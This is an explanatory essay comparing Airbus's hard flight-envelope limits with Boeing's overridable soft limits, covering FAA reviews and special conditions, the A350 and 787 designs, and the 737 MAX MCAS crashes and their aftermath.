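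### What the expert reviews of the 1990s found

In 1994 an A300-600 with conventional control columns crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 people, after its crew had been working against the autopilot. The accident prompted the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a review by American and European regulators and NASA, with advisers from three universities. It covered Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker airliners, including the A320 and the 777. The team found that crews could lose track of what the automation was doing in every maker's aircraft, and considered the problems common to all the types a larger threat than those tied to any one design philosophy.

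The FAA team wanted every crew to know what envelope protection could do and when it was unavailable. It suspected that pilots sometimes relied on protective features, "real or imagined". Many pilots believed that the automatic flight system would always keep the aircraft inside the normal envelope, but some systems would fly it below the stall warning speed or above the maximum operating speed.

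The review team also criticised both designs. It warned that automatic trim and control laws that respond to a demanded manoeuvre, both of which the A320 has, could make it harder for pilots to notice that they were running short of speed and height. It also observed that crews usually discovered unexpected behaviour by watching the aircraft or noticing a control move unexpectedly, and less often from the displays. This supports the moving wheel and column of the 777. A soft limit, however, relies on the pilot to take charge in an emergency, and the team had found crews turning to the automation instead. In 1995 the pilots of a Tarom A310 near Bucharest tried to engage the autopilot while the aircraft was rolling out of control.

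Billings (1991), at NASA's Ames Research Center, had already proposed guidelines for automation built around the people using it in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. In his later book *Aviation Automation*, he traced the main problems to complexity, coupling between systems, autonomy and opacity. Opacity is a fair description of the problem on the A340 over the Atlantic in 2000, when the angle-of-attack protection engaged without any notice to the crew.

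Billings, a researcher outside both companies, also discussed override in passages that Rogers quotes. He asked whether a pilot limited by software still had full authority to avoid a collision. He thought airline pilots might, on rare occasions, need control or engine power up to normal limits "or even beyond", which supports having an override. As an example, Rogers cites the China Airlines 747SP incident of 1985, which comes up often in this debate, probably because there are so few others.

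### Unforeseen cases and pilots under stress

To support his argument that designers cannot foresee every case, Rogers gives three examples:

- The F-16's original limits did not allow for a deep stall, a stable stalled condition that its makers discovered in flight. The computers withheld the control movement needed to recover, which left the pilot with nothing to do but eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override.
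- The designers of the A300's cockpit displays assumed that the aircraft would never roll faster than 40° per second. When one did, during an upset, the displays reset and briefly went blank.
- The A320 at Warsaw delayed its spoilers and reverse thrust after landing. The investigators recommended studying an emergency way for pilots to use them regardless of the computers' logic.

The F-16 is the closest parallel because its pilots faced a real flight limit, but its airframe, unlike the A320's, was unstable. None of the three cases involved an airliner that needed more than 2.5 g.

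The case for hard limits rests on how pilots behave. Evans notes that few pilots experience anything close to 2.5 g in training, and that a typical airline pilot could rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. Such pilots may overshoot a limit they cannot feel or, like the American crews taught to pull at 3° per second, stop far short of it. The terrain tests support the concern about stopping short, since pulling harder worked better in both aircraft. They give much less support to the concern about overshooting, because the 777's soft limits did not produce the overshoots critics feared, even when pilots pulled hard. However, the soft limits did not yield the extra performance their supporters expected.

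Rogers proposed hard limits with an override as a compromise. In one version, which he described to Evans, a switch on the sidestick would raise the limit from 2.5 g to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with a second. John Lauber of Airbus objected that another half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall".

Whether Lauber was right depends on what the switch would turn off. If it raised only the load factor limit and left the angle-of-attack limit in place, it could not cause a stall. At 234 knots, the airliner in the first table could use all of the extra load factor allowed by the first press, but after the second it would reach its angle-of-attack limit at about 3.2 g. At 169 knots neither press would have any effect. But Rogers's paper suggested a button that would "drop" the protections, including the one against stalling, and Lauber's objection to that version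 is strong.

Rogers wanted Boeing to change its design too. His committee suggested that the 777's computers should respond to an abrupt pull on the controls with the maximum safe performance, and let the pilot exceed that limit only by pulling harder. That would have given the 777 most of the A330's strengths in the tests.

### Surprise, faulty sensors and rarity

Unlike the crew at Cali, pilots in a test know that an emergency is coming, and usually which one. A startled pilot may freeze or pull too hard. The tests also used working sensors, so nobody on the pilots' association flights had to decide in a few seconds whether a stall warning was real. An override is most valuable when a false signal makes a protection act against the crew, as happened near Learmonth in 2008.

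Simulators have a further weakness in comparing the two designs, because most cannot sustain 2.5 g for more than an instant, and because a soft limit lets the aircraft enter conditions for which their data may be poor. Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues note in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training* that training pilots to recover from full stalls places new demands on a simulator's model of the aircraft. A comparison that continued past the stall would therefore be only as good as that model. Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues write in *Piloted Simulator Evaluation Results of Flight Physics Based Stall Recovery Guidance* that recent accidents had shown correct stall recovery to be a big challenge, partly because of a lack of training. This counts in favour of a hard limit on angle of attack, but has little bearing on whether load factor should have a hard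 limit.

Tests cannot show how often an airliner needs more than 2.5 g, but accident records could give a rough answer. Investigators would have to look for aircraft that hit the ground in a pull-up at more than 1.58 times their stalling speed and would have cleared it with a few tens of metres more height. They would also have to count the aircraft that crashed because a pilot pulled too hard.

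## What the A350, 787 and other later airliners kept and changed

Airbus has given every airliner it has designed since the A320 a sidestick and hard limits. The 787, the only wholly new airliner Boeing has put into service since the 777, has a control column and limits that pilots can override. Airlines valued commonality, which was another reason to keep the old controls, so this is only moderate evidence that each company still believed in its original reasons. The changes behind the controls are more informative, and several made Airbus and Boeing aircraft more alike.

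### Airbus from the A340 to the A350

Airbus used the A320's sidestick and protections on the A330 and A340, and strengthened the A340's angle-of-attack protection to suit that aircraft's aerodynamics. The sidestick has hardly changed since. The general strength requirements for cockpit controls are based on a pilot pulling with both arms, but a pilot moves a sidestick with one wrist. The figures in the FAA's *Special Conditions* on the A350's sidestick are the same as those for the A320, A340 and A380.

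The first large revision behind the stick came with the A340-600, which entered service in 2002. Traverse and colleagues list three changes:

- The computers damp the bending of the airframe.
- The rudder works by electrical signals alone, without the A320's mechanical link to the pedals.
- The autopilot's commands pass through the same inner control law as the pilot's.

The A340-600's fuselage is about 75 metres long, and a long fuselage flexes, as engineers had found on the fly-by-wire Concorde. Traverse and colleagues treat passenger and crew comfort as one of the constraints on the control laws, partly because constant oscillation tires the crew. They do not explain why Airbus chose an electrical rudder, but the likely reason is to save weight and maintenance. Airbus later fitted it to all new A330s and A340s, not just the long A340-600. A shared inner law lets engineers tune one set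 of responses instead of two.

The A380, which entered service in 2007, was the first airliner to move some of its control surfaces with electrically powered actuators. Enderson Rafael, an airline pilot who has flown the 777 and 787, writes in Air Facts, an online journal for pilots, that A380 and A350 pilots told him these actuators take over if both of the aircraft's hydraulic systems fail. Boeing gave the 777 and 787 a third hydraulic system instead.

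Airbus kept two types of flight control computer, and Traverse and colleagues report two flights that justified this. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat shut down both main computers. On an A340, an unusual fault in one component temporarily disabled all three. On both flights, the simpler secondary computers kept working, but these have fewer of the flight envelope protections. The hard limits are therefore slightly less dependable than basic control of the aircraft. Airbus states that the normal protections survive any single failure but that some or all of them can be lost after several.

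Airbus also began to automate avoidance manoeuvres. Traverse and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the next aircraft would have an autopilot mode to avoid other aircraft, and that the A350 would start from the A380's functions. Airliners already carried a system that detects a collision risk and directs the pilot to climb or descend. The standard response changes the load factor by only about 0.25 g, a sixth of the extra 1.5 g that an Airbus pilot can pull, so the autopilot or a pilot in a 777 can fly it without coming near the load factor limit. Airbus had defended hard limits partly by arguing that they helped pilots in avoidance manoeuvres, but the usual manoeuvre does not need them.

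### What the FAA required of the A350's limits

The general airworthiness rules do not cover flight controls that block a pilot's command, so the FAA writes special conditions for each type that has such a feature. It did so for the pitch and bank limits of the A320, A330, A340 and A380, and later for those of the A350. These conditions are useful evidence because the FAA had to decide what a hard limit must still allow the pilot to do.

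The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on pitch and bank lists the A350's familiar limits of 30° nose up, 15° nose down and 67° of bank. The FAA required that pilots be able to reach 66° of bank with the flaps in and 60° with them out, the angles at which a level turn takes about 2.5 g and 2 g, so Airbus's limit leaves one degree to spare with the flaps in. The 65° limit in the diagram by Briere and colleagues would be one degree too low, so if the FAA applied the same test to the A320, that figure was probably rounded or an early one.

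The nose-up limit must allow the steep climb that an aircraft with powerful engines may need soon after take-off to keep its speed from building up. The nose-down limit must let the crew avoid another aircraft or make an emergency descent at the maximum operating speed.

In its *Special Conditions* (2014) on the A350's load factor limit, the FAA noted that the elevators of a conventional airliner can often produce more than limit load. It wrote that some pilots had become used to having this "excess maneuver capacity" for extreme emergencies such as upset recoveries and collision avoidance. The A350's limit removes that capacity, but the general rules set no handling requirements beyond limit load, and the FAA found no regulatory or safety reason to stop Airbus from using its design.

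The FAA also repeated a version of Airbus's argument about hesitation. It wrote that pilots who are used to the limit "may feel more freedom" to move the stick fully, because they know that the system protects the structure, the stick is light, and the change from the pilot's command to the limit is smooth. It offered no measurements to support this, and the American airlines that Rogers asked in the 1990s were not teaching their pilots to pull the stick fully back.

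| Condition | Load factor the A350 must at least allow |
|---|---|
| Flaps in, up to maximum operating speed | +2.5 g and −1.0 g |
| Flaps in, above maximum operating speed | May fall gradually to +2.25 g |
| Flaps out | +2.0 g and 0 g |

These figures are minimums, so the FAA left Airbus free to allow 2.8 g, and Airbus chose to stop at 2.5 g. The minimums also remove nearly all of the structural saving that makers of aircraft with hard limits could get under the general rules, because an A350 that could not reach 2.5 g at normal speeds would fail the special condition.

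The FAA let other protections end a pull early if the aircraft could still reach the required load in a turn. At 250 knots (129 m/s), an extra 1.5 g bends the flight path upwards at 1.5 × 9.81 / 129 = 0.114 radians per second, or 6.5° per second. A pilot who pulls that hard from straight and level flight reaches the 30° pitch limit in less than five seconds.

The FAA received no comments on the load factor proposal it published in December 2013, and only one, in support, on the proposal for pitch and bank. Pilots' associations and Boeing could have objected. Hard limits had by then been in airline service for 25 years, so the lack of objections may reflect familiarity more than agreement, but the FAA no longer had to defend the principle of using them.

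The A350's "hard limit" on overspeed still lets the pilot exceed the maximum operating speed. In the version the FAA (2014) described when it proposed the rule, the computers start to raise the nose at 10 knots above that speed, or sooner if the aircraft is accelerating fast. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the speed settles 10 knots below the design dive speed. For example, if the maximum operating speed is 340 knots and the design dive speed is 375, the computers start to raise the nose at 350 knots, and a pilot holding the stick fully forward can reach 365. When the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns below 340.

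### Boeing's 787, 747-8 and 777X

The 787 entered service in 2011 with a column and wheel, power levers that move with the autothrottle, and the 777's C*U pitch law. The wheel turns when the autopilot banks the aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness standards* (2007), a set of special conditions proposed for the 787-8, covered five subjects, including electromagnetic interference, engine stoppage and the loads from rolling. None concerned limits on the pilot's commands. This is consistent with soft limits, since the FAA need not check that a pilot can reach 66° of bank in an aircraft that never blocks the wheel.

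The 777 and 787 differ most clearly in how much the computers do between the column and the control surfaces. Rafael felt "filtered" on his first 787 flights, though after 3,000 hours he no longer noticed it. He thought the 787 in Direct mode, without its computers' help, handled like a 777 in Normal mode. If a 787 is slightly above the correct approach path, the system can add drag automatically. He also found the 787 more forgiving of pilot-induced oscillations, which had been a problem in an early 777 landing. Many of the pilots he had seen get into them on Boeings were new to the fleet and came from Airbus aircraft, and he suspected they had lost the habit of using the feel of the controls.

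These are one pilot's impressions, and he gives no figures for the forces or limits. But he had moved between the two types within a few months, so his memory of both was fresh. He calls the roll and yaw protections of the 777 and 787 similar but not the same. A reader commented on his article that the 787's wheel commands a roll rate, as an Airbus sidestick does. Rafael did not confirm this, but if the reader is right, Boeing adopted Airbus's approach to roll control but kept its own approach to pitch.

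Boeing also left the 777's backup cables out of the 787. Rafael considers such backups useful only in extremely unlikely cases. Airbus had made the same judgement about a backup for the A340-600's rudder.

The 747-8, a longer 747 that entered service in 2011, kept conventional pitch controls but used electrical signals for its spoilers and outboard ailerons. The FAA's *Special Conditions* on the aircraft cover a system that moves the outboard ailerons to keep a mild form of flutter, a vibration of the wing in the airflow, at a safe level. In 1978 Boeing had explained why it preferred strengthening a wing to relieving its loads with active controls. With the 747-8 it accepted active controls for a structural problem, but the aircraft is weak evidence of Boeing's views on pilots' authority because it updated an existing design.

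The 777X, a new version of the 777, comes in two models, the 777-8 and 777-9. According to the FAA (2017), both have full-time digital flight controls in pitch, roll and yaw, and a system that reduces the structural loads from braking. Another of the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017) covers loads during a roll, because the pilot's control input goes to a computer and does not directly set how far the ailerons move. These rules concern structural strength and do not indicate that Boeing replaced its soft limits.

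Another FAA rule, applied to both makers, concerns making pilots aware when little control is left. On an aircraft with cables, a pilot can tell from the column roughly how far the elevators have moved. On the A350, the computers may use nearly all of a surface's travel to cope with a failure or rough air while the stick is near its centre, so the pilot may not realise how little is left. The FAA therefore required Airbus to alert the crew when the control surfaces are near their limits. The 787 proposal and the FAA's *Special Conditions* for the 777-9 cover the same subject. Boeing's moving column lets pilots see what the autopilot is commanding, but not how much elevator travel remains.

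### The A350 and the 787 compared

Rafael and the trade press describe the 787's protections without giving their settings, so the table uses the 777's bank figure for it.

| | Airbus A350 | Boeing 787 | Where they agree in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's control | Sidesticks that are not linked and stay still under autopilot | Linked columns and wheels that move with the autopilot | They do not |
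| Pitch law | Stick commands load factor, and the aircraft holds its path on release | C*U, which returns to a speed the pilot has trimmed | With automatic thrust holding the speed |
| Bank | Pilot must hold the stick over beyond 33°, and the roll stops at 67° | Wheel pushes back beyond about 35°, with no stop | Up to 67° |
| Stall | Full back stick gives the greatest permitted angle of attack | Nose-up trim stops and the column grows heavier | Until the pilot pulls through the resistance |
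| Overspeed | Nose rises, and speed settles 10 knots below design dive speed | Column resists, with no stop | Until close to design dive speed |
| Load factor | Stops at 2.5 g with flaps in | No stop | Up to 2.5 g |
| Override | None in Normal Law | By force, or by switching off the flight computers | They do not |

The A350 resists excessive bank, angle of attack and speed, then stops them at a hard limit. The 787 also resists them but has no hard limit. For load factor, the A350 adds no special resistance before its 2.5 g limit, and the 787 adds none at all.

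An A350 gives its pilots less warning by feel, however. In a steep turn, the pilot flying feels only the ordinary spring of a stick held off centre, without the motor force that pushes a Boeing's wheel back, and the other pilot feels nothing because the sticks are not linked. This difference affects every hand-flown turn, whereas the Boeing's lack of a hard stop matters only in an emergency that most crews will never meet.

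There is not yet enough service data to show which arrangement is safer. Airbus' *Safety innovation #1* counts more than 200 million flights by the end of 2021 on fly-by-wire airliners, including Boeing's and Embraer's. Malinge's rate for the newest generation was 0.01 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, so another 200 million flights at that rate would produce about two. That is too few to compare the safety of hard and soft limits, even if the aircraft were otherwise identical.

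Regulators have begun to treat flight limits as an ordinary part of fly-by-wire design. According to the FAA (2023), in April 2014 it asked an advisory committee to recommend common standards for aircraft that limit the pilot. These would replace the separate conditions it had been writing for general limiting, load factor, high speed, pitch and roll. In the 2023 rule, the FAA acknowledged that preventing excursions can also restrict manoeuvring. It did not settle whether limits should be hard or soft, and required only that the protection not interfere with the manoeuvres a crew needs in normal and emergency flying.

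### What other makers chose

Bombardier of Canada, which had no earlier fly-by-wire family to match, designed the aircraft now called the Airbus A220 with sidesticks. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) on its pitch- and roll-limiting functions came three years before Airbus took over the programme, so the limits did not originate with Airbus. Embraer kept columns on its E-Jet regional airliners, which Airbus lists among aircraft with envelope protection. Airbus also lists Russia's Sukhoi Superjet, which has sidesticks. Another Russian airliner, the MC-21, has active sidesticks, with motors that move one pilot's stick when the other pilot moves theirs and can make a stick push back near a limit. Gulfstream had already chosen active sidesticks for its G500 and G600 business jets.

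Active sidesticks weaken Rogers's suggestion that the sidestick left Airbus little choice about hard limits. Designers can now link sidesticks, make them move with the autopilot and make them heavier near a limit. The research Rogers mentioned may still be a reason not to use force as the only barrier on a short stick. But sidesticks can now provide the shared feel that Boeing valued, so unlinked sticks are harder to justify on technical grounds than they were in 1984. Cost and commonality remain good reasons for Airbus to keep them.

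### Boeing after the 737 MAX

The strongest pressure on Boeing's approach came from the 737 MAX, the latest version of its short-haul jet, which is not fly-by-wire. It had a new function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down at high angles of attack. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, and the two resulting crashes killed 346 people.

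Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and counter it within four seconds, The Columbian reported. David Calhoun, who became chief executive in January 2020, called this "a judgment everybody wishes they hadn't made". He blamed long-standing assumptions about how pilots react and denied that Boeing had traded safety for cost. Robert Clifford, a lawyer for some of the families, replied that Boeing was blaming pilots it had not wanted to train. Messages that Boeing had recently disclosed supported part of his complaint, showing that in 2017 its chief technical pilot had worked to dissuade Lion Air, the airline of the first crash, from giving its pilots simulator training for the MAX. The programme aimed to keep training to a minimum, which is the commercial benefit of building aircraft that feel alike.

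The crashes bear on both sides of the argument about override. MCAS repeatedly took control from the crew because of a bad sensor, the danger supporters of soft limits had always stressed. Yet the design also relied on pilots to understand a surprising situation and act quickly, as a soft limit does in an emergency. Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once for each event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column, which in effect applies the 777's rule to MCAS.

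On 22 January 2020, days after he took over, Calhoun told reporters that Boeing would start again on its proposed mid-sized airliner. He said the company might have to "start with the flight control philosophy" before turning to the aircraft itself. FlightGlobal, The Columbian and Aviation Week reported the remark. Aviation Week's *Boeing Heads Back to Drawing Board on NMA* also quoted him as saying that he had discussed the matter with the FAA. He added that Boeing had "always favored airplanes that required more pilot flying than maybe our competitor did".

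Aviation Week took this to mean that Boeing might move closer to Airbus. That is a reasonable reading, but Calhoun did not mention hard limits. Boeing could automate more of the flying without adding them, as it did on the 787, which does more for its pilots than the 777 and still lets them override it. Calhoun was also speaking to the press in the middle of a crisis, when a promise to rethink pilots and automation committed Boeing to little.

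Before the 2023 Paris Air Show, Calhoun said that Boeing's next new aircraft would have more autonomous systems, working alongside existing functions such as autopilots. ATW's *Boeing Plans More Autonomy, Internal Parts Production On Next Airplane* quotes him as saying that "autonomy is a safety argument", because he saw human error as the largest obstacle to ending accidents. Ziegler had believed much the same. Calhoun said Boeing was not aiming to remove pilots from the flight deck, but he did not say whether pilots would be able to override the new systems.

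Boeing has not had a new aircraft in which to apply any change in its thinking about flight controls. In November 2022, Calhoun ruled out launching one before the end of the decade and wanted technology that would cut operating costs by 20 to 30% first (AIN, 2022). The following year, he expected to deliver the next all-new jet in the mid-2030s, The Columbian reported.

In 2020 Calhoun also said that shortcomings in the MAX's certification would change how the 777X was certified, according to The Columbian. That change concerns how closely Boeing and the FAA check the design, not whether pilots can override its flight control system. In July 2026 Boeing still expected to deliver the first 777-9 in 2027, seven years later than originally planned.

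Kelly Ortberg, who succeeded Calhoun in 2024, has said less about the cockpit. In The Irish Times' *Boeing says it will be ready to fund new plane programme by 2030* (2026), he discussed progress towards the three things he wants before a launch: sound finances, demand from airlines and mature technology. He thought the market was less ready than a year earlier and would not describe the aircraft beyond saying that the current baseline used a conventional enclosed engine. Airbus plans to launch a new narrow-body in 2030. When Boeing launched the 777, its engineers could study an Airbus with hard limits already in service, but this time the two companies may have to choose their controls at about the same time.
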